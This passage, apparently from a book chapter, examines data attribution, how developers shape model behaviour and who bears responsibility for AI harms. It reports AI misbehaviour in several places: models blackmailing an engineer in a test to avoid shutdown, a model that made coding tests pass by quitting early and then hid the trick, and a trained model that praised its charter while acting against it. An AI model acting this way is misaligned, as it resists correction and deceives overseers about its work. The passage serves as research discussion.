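When prediction fails, a developer can try to work backwards from the behaviour to the examples. Data attribution, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines it, estimates how a model's output would change if a training example were missing or counted for more or less. The most direct method is to leave out one example, train again and compare. If $L(z_{\text{test}}, w)$ is the loss on a test case with the original weights and $w_{-i}$ are the weights after training without example $i$, the leave-one-out influence of that example is

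$$L(z_{\text{test}}, w_{-i}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, w)$$

A positive result means that the example was helping, since the loss is higher without it.

Imagine a repair shop that predicts how long a job will take from the average of its past jobs. It has four records, of 2, 4, 6 and 12 hours, so it predicts 6. The next job takes 4 hours. With squared error as the loss, the loss is $(6-4)^2 = 4$. Leaving out each record in turn gives:

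| Record left out | New prediction | New loss | Leave-one-out influence | Influence-function estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 7.33 | 11.11 | +7.11 | +4 |
| 4 hours | 6.67 | 7.11 | +3.11 | +2 |
| 6 hours | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 hours | 4 | 0 | −4 | −6 |

Without the 12-hour job, the prediction would have been exactly right. Without the 2-hour job, it would have been further off.

Getting these answers required calculating four new averages. Doing the same for the insecure code would require 6,000 new training runs, and doing it for a corpus of billions of web pages would require billions.

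### Estimating influence without retraining

The last column of the table comes from an influence function, a technique that Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces it to statistics of the 1970s. Instead of removing an example, it asks what would happen if the example counted for a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ more in training:

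$$\left.\frac{dL(z_{\text{test}}, w_\varepsilon)}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, w)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i, w)$$

$w_\varepsilon$ stands for the weights that training would reach with the extra emphasis. The gradient $\nabla L(z_i, w)$ describes how the loss on the training example changes as each weight changes. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves. Multiplying the gradient by $-H^{-1}$ gives the shift in the weights that the extra emphasis would cause. The test gradient $\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, w)$ then converts that shift into a change in loss on the test case.

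Each of $n$ examples normally has a weight of $1/n$ in training, so removing one is like setting $\varepsilon$ to $-1/n$. For the repair shop, the test gradient is $2(6-4) = 4$, the Hessian is 2 and the gradient for the 12-hour job is $2(6-12) = -12$. The formula gives $-4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-12) = 24$. Multiplying by $-1/4$ gives an estimated change of −6, compared with the true −4. The estimates rank the four records correctly, but their sizes are wrong because losing one record in four is not a tiny change. With thousands of records, the estimates would be very close to the true changes.

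The formula is harder to apply to language models. It assumes that the loss can go no lower, but developers usually stop training before that point. The Hessian of a model with a billion weights would also have a billion times a billion entries. Researchers therefore approximate the Hessian, compress the gradients or leave the Hessian out. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) describes methods that leave it out and simply measure how similar a training example's gradient is to the test case's.

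### Dividing credit between examples

Leave-one-out influence fails when examples are redundant. Suppose two websites publish the same false claim, and a model learns it if either page is in the training data. Removing one page changes nothing, so each page has zero influence, even though together they caused the error. Likewise, no single approval among the loan officers' 55 decided the lender's result.

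Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by averaging over every order in which the examples could join the training set:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the full set of $n$ examples, and $v(S)$ is the result of training on only the examples in $S$, such as the probability that the model repeats the claim. The model learns the claim from whichever of the two websites comes first in the order. Each comes first half the time, so each gets a credit of one half. An unrelated third page gets no credit. The credits always add up to the total effect, which makes Shapley values attractive for sharing out payment or blame.

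This takes much more computation, however, because twenty examples can form more than a million training sets. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), a study of how to trace undesirable outputs, calls methods that retrain in this way infeasible even for moderately sized models. A newer method, In-Run Data Shapley, avoids retraining by approximating the values from calculations made during training.

### How well attribution works on language models

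A developer can check an attribution method by retraining. To compute one common measure, the linear datamodeling score, developers train models on random subsets of the data and test whether the method's estimates predict those models' outputs. Because this takes a lot of computation for language models, researchers often rely on indirect tests, such as whether the method can find a document that states a fact the model has repeated.

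*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) shows how little direct evidence there can be for an attribution method. Its main test measures how much the top-ranked examples together raise the probability of a given sentence. To check this indirect test, the researchers retrained a model from scratch without the top 20, 50 or 100 examples, between 0.1% and 0.6% of the training data. They could do this for only four sentences, on a training set of roughly 17,000 examples.

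The results of such checks are mixed at best. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* cites several studies that found influence functions unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites others in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed examples or changed their weight. A developer might therefore delete the top-ranked examples and see little change in the behaviour.

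*Under the Influence* (2026), which tests influence functions on pretraining data, points out that a training document may also score highly because it shares an incidental feature with the test case. For example, if a model makes a false claim about a vaccine in the style of a news report, the top-ranked documents might be news reports about something else. Earlier evaluations on pretraining data did not explicitly check that high-scoring documents had the relevant property.

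Some researchers accept these limits and see attribution mainly as a way to understand training. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution's distinctive use is explanation, and that the examples that have influenced a model most are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

### Tracing a single harmful answer

Attribution would give a developer investigating a harmful answer a ranked list of training examples that may have caused it. If the top document contains the same false claim in the same words, it is a strong lead. The list would be harder to use in the cases above, because the examples behind advice to hire a hitman might be insecure code, and those behind a fondness for owls would be lists of numbers. Even if the ranking were perfect, someone reading those examples could reasonably dismiss it as a mistake.

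Retraining without the suspect examples would provide better evidence, but about the model's tendencies, not about individual answers. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 20% of its answers to some question, and in 5% after retraining without 100 suspect examples. Those examples account for three-quarters of the harmful answers, but nobody can tell whether they caused a particular one, because the model's output is partly random. The developer would also have to retrain several times with different random seeds, with and without the examples, to be sure the difference didn't come from underspecification.

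Tracing a behaviour to a whole data set is much easier than tracing it to single examples. Betley and colleagues did this by replacing the insecure code with secure code, which made the malicious answers go away. Their comparison needed an extra training run on each data set instead of 6,000, and it gave more reliable evidence than any influence score. They could make it because they already suspected the code, the only thing they had added. A developer who has mixed web pages, raters' choices, users' conversations and other models' output into one assistant has many more possible causes to check, and may not have recorded where each example came from.

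## What developers can still decide

Developers can change a behaviour without knowing which examples caused it. They can drop a whole subject from the training data, add their own text, change the rewards used in training, or give the finished model new instructions. Authors and users can contribute text and ratings, but they can't delete other people's or choose the rewards. The developers' powers are the best reason to think that control has stayed with them, though some work much better than others.

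### Leaving text out

Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, used two kinds of filter to keep Russian state propaganda out of the training data for a model covering 34 European languages. It first blocked known propaganda sites, including outlets under EU sanctions, which it was legally obliged to exclude. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, the remaining Russian text contained a lot of anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material. Tilde therefore sorted this text into 200 clusters, using a statistical method that groups documents by the words they share. It then removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. These clusters held about 5% of the Russian documents.

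Tilde justifies filtering by topic by arguing that Russian law has distorted what people write on these subjects. Publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can lead to up to 15 years in prison, so Russian web pages about the war mostly express one view. Tilde thought its text in other languages came from places where people could disagree more freely.

But because the filter worked by topic, it removed any Russian-language criticism of the war in those clusters along with the propaganda. Tilde acknowledges that it may also have lost social and cultural nuance from places such as forums. It hasn't tested the model for political bias, partly because no suitable tests exist for most of the model's languages. Tilde controlled the model's training documents, but nobody has measured how this changed the model's answers about the war.

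Developers also decide how often a model sees the text they keep. Tilde had 9.8 billion tokens of Latvian and 397 billion of English. It repeated text in the smaller languages up to about 2.5 times and gave languages equal exposure at the beginning and end of training. Professional editors found fewer than one error per 100 words in the model's Latvian, compared with three for EuroLLM and almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. Tilde couldn't afford to train a second model with ordinary proportions, so it is unclear how much the rebalancing reduced errors.

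O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with and without a filter. They wanted to remove knowledge related to biological weapons, and used a public set of less dangerous biology questions as a stand-in for it. The filter first checked each document for a list of suspect terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to remove. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

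The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, scored close to chance on the harder version of the biology test and about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the forbidden subject, whereas earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps. A developer can therefore prevent a model from learning something in a way that outsiders cannot easily reverse, even if they have its weights.

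But when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well, so a chatbot that can search the web may recover what the filter removed. The filter also discards harmless text. In the last stage of training, the list of terms flagged 9.36% of documents, and the classifier cleared nearly half of those.

Filtering seems to work less well on tendencies than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on text filtered for toxicity did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that a model can learn a precise scientific fact only from the few documents that contain it, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If so, filters work better against planted facts that few other pages mention than against attitudes spread throughout the corpus.

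### Adding text about well-behaved AI

A developer can also try to outweigh an attitude by adding text that expresses a different one. Web pages contain many stories about AI systems that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such stories make a model behave the same way. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens and changed only the text about AI. For two of the models, they added documents written by other models, which made up about 1% of the training data. These included news articles, research papers and science fiction in which an AI behaved either well or badly.

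The test questions offered a choice between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the harmful action. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second:

| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
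|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The researchers had produced thousands of documents targeting each question in the first set, but the second set shows a similar improvement without such targeted documents.

The effect also persisted after post-training. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. Adding the documents only at the end of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding ten times as many throughout, so a developer could apply the method to a model it had already trained. The method lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to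 four percentage points.

Tice and colleagues tested small models on multiple-choice questions and trained each version only once. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI chose harmful actions less often than the ordinary one, the opposite of what one might expect. The added documents also failed to protect models against the emergent misalignment that narrow fine-tuning can cause.

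O'Brien and colleagues were similarly surprised when they tried to strengthen their filter by adding training documents with false information about biology. The filtered models' scores on the biology test often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Developers who write training text can choose what to teach, but the model may not learn what they intended.

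### Turning written principles into training data

Companies now write long documents setting out how their models should behave. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, which turns written principles into training examples. A model answers a question, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten version. A model then compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replace human ratings of harm in preference training. In the 2022 version, people still rated helpfulness.

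The original constitution was a short list of principles. The version Anthropic published in January 2026 is a long essay that describes the character Anthropic wants its model Claude to have and explains the reasons for most of its requirements. OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to a rulebook. It ranks instructions by source, so OpenAI's rules override those of businesses that build on its models, and those businesses' rules override users' requests. OpenAI has also trained models on the text of its safety policies and taught them to reason about how a policy applies before answering.

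*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses its constitution in training. The work began after earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Most of Anthropic's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, while the test gave the model tools and a goal. The researchers concluded that the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AI systems behave in dramatic stories. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

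They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted temptations very similar to those in three tests of misbehaviour. This lowered the average rate of misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. Training on new examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked at least as well, even though the assistant itself faced no temptation. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

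According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on this test. Haiku 4.5's score means little because Anthropic had trained it and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios modelled on the test. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than later models in very different situations. The later models' scores are more impressive because Anthropic did not train them on those scenarios, but the test was public by then, so their pretraining data may have included descriptions of it.

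### How easily later examples override the principles

Independent researchers have found that this kind of training can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI chooses crews for trading ships. One set of documents described AI dispatchers that follow a seven-rule charter, and another described dispatchers that choose the cheapest crew to maximise profit. They trained each model on one set, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which both motives led to the same choice.

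When the researchers later made the two motives conflict, the model trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time. They then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed so that the right answer was the profitable crew instead of the one the charter required. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time, even though it had also been trained on 190 million tokens about it.

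This probably happened because the other 8,028 examples fitted either motive and so didn't counteract the 164, much as the packing company's tomato photos fitted either colour or size. In a real post-training set, 2% of examples could easily reward something the constitution forbids without anyone planning it, for example because raters slightly prefer flattery.

The model was also less reliable on rules that its training had described but not demonstrated. The researchers fine-tuned it on decisions that illustrated five of the charter's seven rules. It followed those five almost perfectly but the other two only 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on the charter. For a smaller model, training on the charter raised the rate on those two rules only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank further when the researchers replaced worked examples of the two rules in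 the charter documents with general descriptions.

These results don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's, which improved during later training. Anthropic controlled that training and could make it agree with the constitution, while Baines and colleagues deliberately introduced a conflict. They also acknowledge that their methods may differ from those of leading companies, which publish few details. Together, the two studies suggest that written principles can guide a model in situations its later training leaves open, but only if very little of that training conflicts with them.

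### The model that writes the examples

Other models wrote the documents in these experiments. Tice and colleagues generated nearly 15 million documents with models from several organisations, including OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to write dilemmas, answer them and revise the answers to fit the constitution. Without the revision step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%, so the result depended heavily on how well Claude could interpret the constitution.

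That ability came from earlier training data. A model writing about an honest AI draws on what novelists, philosophers and forum users have written about honesty, and on the judgements of the raters who helped train it. The developer chooses the principle, but many other people have influenced how the model interprets it. An existing model's poor judgement can also limit the next one's training. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they selected examples with the preference model that Anthropic was then using for RLHF than when they used a purpose-written prompt, because the preference model was a poor judge of conduct in these scenarios.

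A person can read a sample of the generated documents and reject bad ones, but nobody can read 15 million. Even a careful reader may miss a preference that a teacher model passes on through text that looks unrelated to it. Replacing web authors with a model gives the developer much more say over the subject and tone of the training data, but the sources that the model learned from still have some influence.

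### Rewards from automatic checks

For some tasks, a developer can avoid human judgement almost entirely. A program can compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run the model's code against tests. Rewards based on these checks, often called verifiable rewards, have become a standard part of training models to reason.

In one widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, the model makes several attempts at each problem. The program gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and compares it with the rest of the group:

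$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Training makes attempts more likely when $A_i$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The developer can only reinforce answers that the model already produces some of the time, as is also true of a hostile user with a thumbs-up button.

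The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that training of this kind, without demonstrations of how to reason, had raised one of its models' scores from 15.6% to 71.0% on problems from a US mathematics competition. This is probably the clearest case of a developer improving a model far beyond what imitating its data had achieved. The training still depended on the people who wrote the problems and answers, but their opinions about style or politics hardly affected the result.

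However, a program checks only what somebody thought to test. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a model rewarded for passing coding tests sometimes learned to make the program quit before the tests ran, which the software counted as a pass. When the company also penalised the model for writing about such tricks in its reasoning, the model often kept using them but stopped mentioning them. A developer can add a test to close a loophole, but only after discovering it.

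Checking a model's answer also doesn't reveal why the model gave it. In their shipping experiment, Baines and colleagues replaced ordinary fine-tuning with rewards from a program that could check only whether the model chose the right crew. In the training decisions, the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the model answered without reasoning first, reading about the charter now made little difference, and the model tended to choose the cheaper crew when the charter and profit conflicted. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheaper crew.

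### Grok and instructions at run time

A developer can change how a finished model behaves within hours by rewriting its system prompt. Attempts by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to change its chatbot Grok in 2025 show how quickly this works and how badly it can go wrong. In June, Grok wrote in reply to a user on X, the social network Musk also owns, that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk replied that this was false and that Grok was "parroting legacy media". Days later he wrote that xAI would use a new version of Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and retrain on the result, because models trained on uncorrected data contained too much garbage.

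Some evidence suggests that training data generally leans left. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify samples from six open data sets. Left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones in the four pretraining sets, and 4.5 and 6.3 times as common in the two post-training sets. Filtering for quality hardly changed the balance. Across eight policy issues, the average correlation between the positions in the data and those of models trained on it was 0.88.

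This doesn't prove that the documents caused the models' views, and eight issues are a small sample. A difference in numbers doesn't make a statement false, so the study can't settle Musk's dispute with Grok about violence. xAI doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't tell how closely its mixture resembles these.

Rewriting a corpus takes a long time, so xAI used instructions instead. In early July, it used Grok's published system prompt to instruct the model to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X. xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims.

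In an apology on 12 July, xAI blamed a change to code that supplied Grok with instructions, and said the underlying model was not at fault. The change was live for 16 hours and included instructions to be unafraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. According to xAI, this made Grok repeat extremist views from users' posts. The company had been trying to free Grok from one set of sources, but the change gave more influence to users of its own network.

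The New York Times later tested how Grok's answers to political questions changed with its instructions. It reported that by 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, mainly about government and the economy, but to the left on about a third, mostly about social issues. Musk said that month that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both extremes. xAI could reverse a change it disliked, but it had much less success in producing the political outlook its owner wanted.

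The case also shows how an owner's opinions can enter a model without anyone writing them into a prompt. Users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. xAI explained that the model's reasoning had led it to look for the company's or Musk's views, and changed the instructions to stop this.

### Testing and withdrawing a model

Evaluation is supposed to catch such failures before release. Its main weakness is that developers can test only for problems they have thought of, as OpenAI found when it had no required test for sycophancy. A test also loses much of its value once the developer trains the model to pass it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public account of the work on blackmail, says that training on prompts very similar to those in the test greatly reduced blackmail but did not improve results on a separate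 assessment.

Asking a model about its principles may reveal very little about whether it follows them. In the shipping experiment, one model followed the charter 90% of the time and another 13%, yet in conversation both gave accurate answers about the rules and expressed about equal support for them. The difference appeared only in decisions that forced a choice between the charter and profit, so a developer needs tests in which a model's principles conflict with another goal.

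If a fault does reach the public, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can restore an older version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A developer that releases a model's weights for download cannot recall every copy, so it has to make most of its decisions before release. The main attraction of filtering pretraining data is that every downloaded copy includes the safeguard.

### The concentration of power

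Developers' ability to resist outside influence also gives them great power. Tilde's topic filter removed propaganda for a war, but the same software could remove criticism of a government or of the developer. In an experiment by Tice and colleagues, documents making up 1% of the training data outweighed what everybody else had written about AI. The researchers acknowledge that people with bad intentions could use the same kind of method to instil their own values.

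Smaller organisations can train models too. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on advanced chips for each model, which would cost $40,000 if each hour cost $2. Tilde used some 1.5 million hours on a publicly funded European supercomputer. People can also retrain any model whose weights are public, and the shipping experiment suggests that they might need few examples to change its priorities. But these models are much less capable than the leading assistants. A few firms choose the data, rewards and instructions for the assistants that hundreds of millions of people use, and a user who objects can only complain or switch to another firm.

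There are good arguments for leaving these decisions to the developer. Raters, users and authors want incompatible things, and combining their preferences automatically can produce a result that nobody chose. A company can write one document, resolve the contradictions in it and train the model to follow it. If the document is public, others can compare it with the model's behaviour, as they could when GPT-4o's flattery violated the Model Spec. They can also blame the company and demand an explanation from it, which they couldn't do with several million web authors.

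A coherent document can still be wrong, or favour the people who wrote it. When Tilde decided that Russian-language writing on war and history was too distorted to use, it decided on behalf of Russian speakers in several countries, few of whom will ever hear of it. Tilde published fairly persuasive reasons, which is more than most developers offer, but the people affected had no part in the decision and no way to appeal against it.

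In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write the rules an AI should follow. Participants voted on one another's proposals and could add their own, producing 1,127 statements and more than 38,000 votes. The organisers used software to find statements supported across groups with different opinions, and turned the most widely supported ones into a constitution. About half of it overlapped in meaning with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

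Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The models performed about equally well on language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test covering nine characteristics, such as age, disability and religion. The two models scored similarly on a measure of political opinions. The experiment gave no evidence that public input makes a model less useful, but because the two constitutions were fairly similar, it was unlikely to reveal a large loss of usefulness.

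The process gave the participants influence but not control. Anthropic and its partner chose whom to invite, suggested the first statements, removed some they considered unsuitable and edited the rest into principles. The participants were all from one country, and they couldn't require Anthropic to use the result in a product or revise it if the model behaved badly. Looking for agreement between groups also tends to leave out the most contested questions, where a company's own choice matters most.

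Giving the public a formal say would require stronger rights. A standing panel could have authority over certain parts of a constitution, with the company obliged to follow its decisions or publish its reasons for refusing. The panel would also need access to the model and some say over how to test it, because a public that controlled only the constitution's wording might not get the behaviour it voted for. The shipping model, for example, could recite its charter and claim to prefer it while choosing the cheaper crew.

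## Who answers for behaviour that came from data

When a model harms someone, that person may want an explanation, compensation or an assurance that it won't happen again. The developer is the obvious party to ask, since it chose the data, the rewards and the tests. But developers often can't predict what a model will learn from their data, and it can seem unfair to blame people for something they couldn't foresee.

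### Matthias's argument

In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for a growing class of machine actions there is nobody whom it would be just to hold responsible. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely between alternatives in the light of them.
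2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
3. People who can't predict a machine's actions don't have enough control over them.
4. It is therefore unjust to hold the manufacturer or the operator responsible for those actions.

Matthias thinks the operating manual determines who is responsible for an ordinary machine. The manufacturer hands control to the operator by specifying what the device will do, and the operator then answers for normal use. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

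Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that a technician steers from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, so society bears the loss.

In a second version, the vehicle steers itself and learns. It stores a video image of each stretch of ground it crosses, with an estimate of how easy it was to cross. When it reaches similar-looking ground, it uses that estimate to decide whether to go around. The vehicle falls into a hole again, but the operator gave no command that caused the fall. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on facts it gathered on Mars, which were never part of the program. Matthias says the programmer has transferred part of her control to the environment.

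The argument is strongest for machines that never stop learning, because they keep changing after they are tested. The developers of most chat assistants, however, train a version, fix its weights and can test it before release. OpenAI could have tested GPT-4o for flattery, even though it could not have listed every flattering answer the model would give.

Developers have a better excuse for emergent misalignment. Before researchers reported that training on insecure code could make a model recommend a hitman, a company could hardly have been expected to check for it. Publication of that result weakened the excuse. What a developer can foresee depends partly on what others have discovered, so an accident that would have been blameless before the result was published may be negligent now.

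### Choosing to deploy an unpredictable system

Even if nobody could have predicted the fall, somebody decided to send a vehicle that would learn from the ground. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote about lifts that adapt to the traffic in a building. He says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but distinguishes this from responsibility for what a lift does on a particular day.

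The difference matters less when errors are frequent enough for their number to be predicted. Suppose a lender expects its model to wrongly refuse 1% of good applicants. With 10,000 good applicants a year, it can foresee about 100 wrongful refusals, although it can't say whom they will affect. Matthias replies that statistics are no guarantee against errors, and so don't help to assign responsibility. This is reasonable when deciding who is to blame for one particular refusal. But the lender adopted the model knowing roughly how many people it would harm, and could have set up an appeal process or put money aside for compensation.

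When an AI system acts by itself, compensating people for harm is a poor substitute for preventing it. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) observes that AI agents already delete databases, advise patients and generate legal documents, and that their errors can't simply be undone.

Some philosophers hold that anyone who deploys a machine knowing that it might go wrong accepts responsibility for what it does. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, call this the "moral gambit" solution and object that it would hold people responsible when they aren't. A traveller knows that her plane might crash, but if she takes proper care and it crashes anyway, she is not responsible for her own death. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the traveller mainly risks her own life, while a developer exposes other people to risk and usually profits from it.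 Still, the objection shows that knowing about a risk isn't enough to make someone responsible for the outcome. Responsibility also depends on how large the risk was, who bore it and what precautions the developer took.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke would hold users responsible instead. They argue that a machine has no right to act freely, because it can't recognise other people's rights or take the blame for violating them. It can act only under a right lent by its user, who therefore answers for its actions from the start. They expect this to indirectly push companies to make safer machines. The proposal suits a lender that picks a credit model and profits from it. It is much harder to accept when a user made a rash decision because GPT-4o encouraged it, since OpenAI knew far more than the user did about how it had trained the model.

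Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, distinguishes deciding to use a machine that nobody controls from deciding whether anyone should answer for it. Matthias treats these as one decision. Under strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm without proof of fault, societies already hold people to account for outcomes they couldn't control. Johnson accepts that a responsibility gap could arise, but only if people choose to allow one. This is a good answer to who should pay, but it leaves Matthias's first premise largely intact as a claim about blame, because a company can owe compensation under strict liability without having done anything wrong.

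### Four gaps instead of one

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias identified only one of four gaps. That one, the culpability gap, occurs when something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. A moral accountability gap occurs when people can't explain their own decisions to one another, as when a doctor can't give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from software. A public accountability gap occurs when officials can't explain a decision to citizens, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the program. An active responsibility gap occurs when the people who build or use a system don't see preventing harm as their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it.

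A case can involve one of these gaps without the others. At St George's, Franglen could have explained any applicant's score, and several people were to blame. The school mainly lacked active responsibility, because staff who heard about the problem did little to fix it. A Chicago resident with a high score on the police's Strategic Subject List might have wanted a public explanation even if the city had already punished an officer whose false report had raised the score.

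Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias a fatalist for treating the responsibility gap as new and unsolvable. They point out that large bureaucracies produced similar gaps long before machine learning. They also criticise "deflationists", who think that old remedies are enough. Two of these, Simpson and Müller, compare learning machines to bridges, which occasionally collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable precautions. They argue that society can accept some accidents being nobody's fault if developers make the risk as low as technology allows and limit the risk to each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but reply that the comparison assumes an agreed standard of reasonable care, and that standard is still disputed for AI.

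They also warn against expecting a new law or technical tool to solve everything. Under a strict liability rule, for example, a victim might get her money quickly but still not know why the system harmed her.

### Many hands

Responsibility for a harm is often hard to assign because too many people contributed to it. Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) listed this "problem of many hands" among four barriers to accountability for computer systems. The others were dismissing errors as inevitable "bugs", using the computer as a scapegoat, and letting companies own software while disclaiming liability for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, found in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) that machine learning had strengthened all four barriers.

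One team may define the task and collect the data, another train the model, and others choose the best version and monitor it after release. Many teams start from another company's model, which also had many contributors. Machine learning also gives developers new excuses. If a tumour detector is 94% accurate, as its developers promised, they can dismiss each mistake as part of the expected 6%, even though people decided that this error rate was acceptable. They can also blame chance, such as the random order of the training examples.

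Companies can avoid responsibility for a system by citing trade secrets when outsiders ask to audit it, or by saying that the user misused it. Cooper and colleagues give accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot as an example of blaming the user. They also point out that inviting users to help design a system gives a company more people to blame, possibly including those it harmed. Data sources could become scapegoats in the same way. For example, a company could say that its model flatters people because users rewarded flattery.

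Cooper and colleagues describe tracing harms through a chain of models as "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier". This is plausible for identifying which team chose a data set or which company supplied a model, because people can record those decisions. It is less plausible for identifying the training examples behind an answer, since data attribution is still unreliable for language models. But a company can answer for its decision to train a model on users' ratings without knowing which ratings made the model flattering.

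Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke worry that nobody will be accountable if everybody in a group is responsible. Cooper and colleagues propose auditing each stage of development separately and imposing strict liability on those best placed to prevent the harm. This avoids the problem only if the law makes clear in advance which company is liable. A victim would then know whom to claim from, and the company that paid her could try to recover the money from its suppliers.

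### OpenAI's acceptance of responsibility

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI accepted responsibility for how it had used people's ratings rather than blaming its users, writing that "it’s ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". It could do so without having foreseen the result.

Several philosophers likewise distinguish being accountable for something from being to blame for it. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, attributes to Nissenbaum the view that a person can be accountable for what her subordinate, pet or machine does without being responsible for it. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design even when they don't deserve blame for harm those systems cause.

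OpenAI's statement still provided only partial accountability. Both Johnson and Cooper et al. use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which an accountable party must explain its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and possibly impose consequences. OpenAI published an unusually full explanation, but it decided what to disclose, and the statement gave users no power to demand more.

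### Whether data sources should answer

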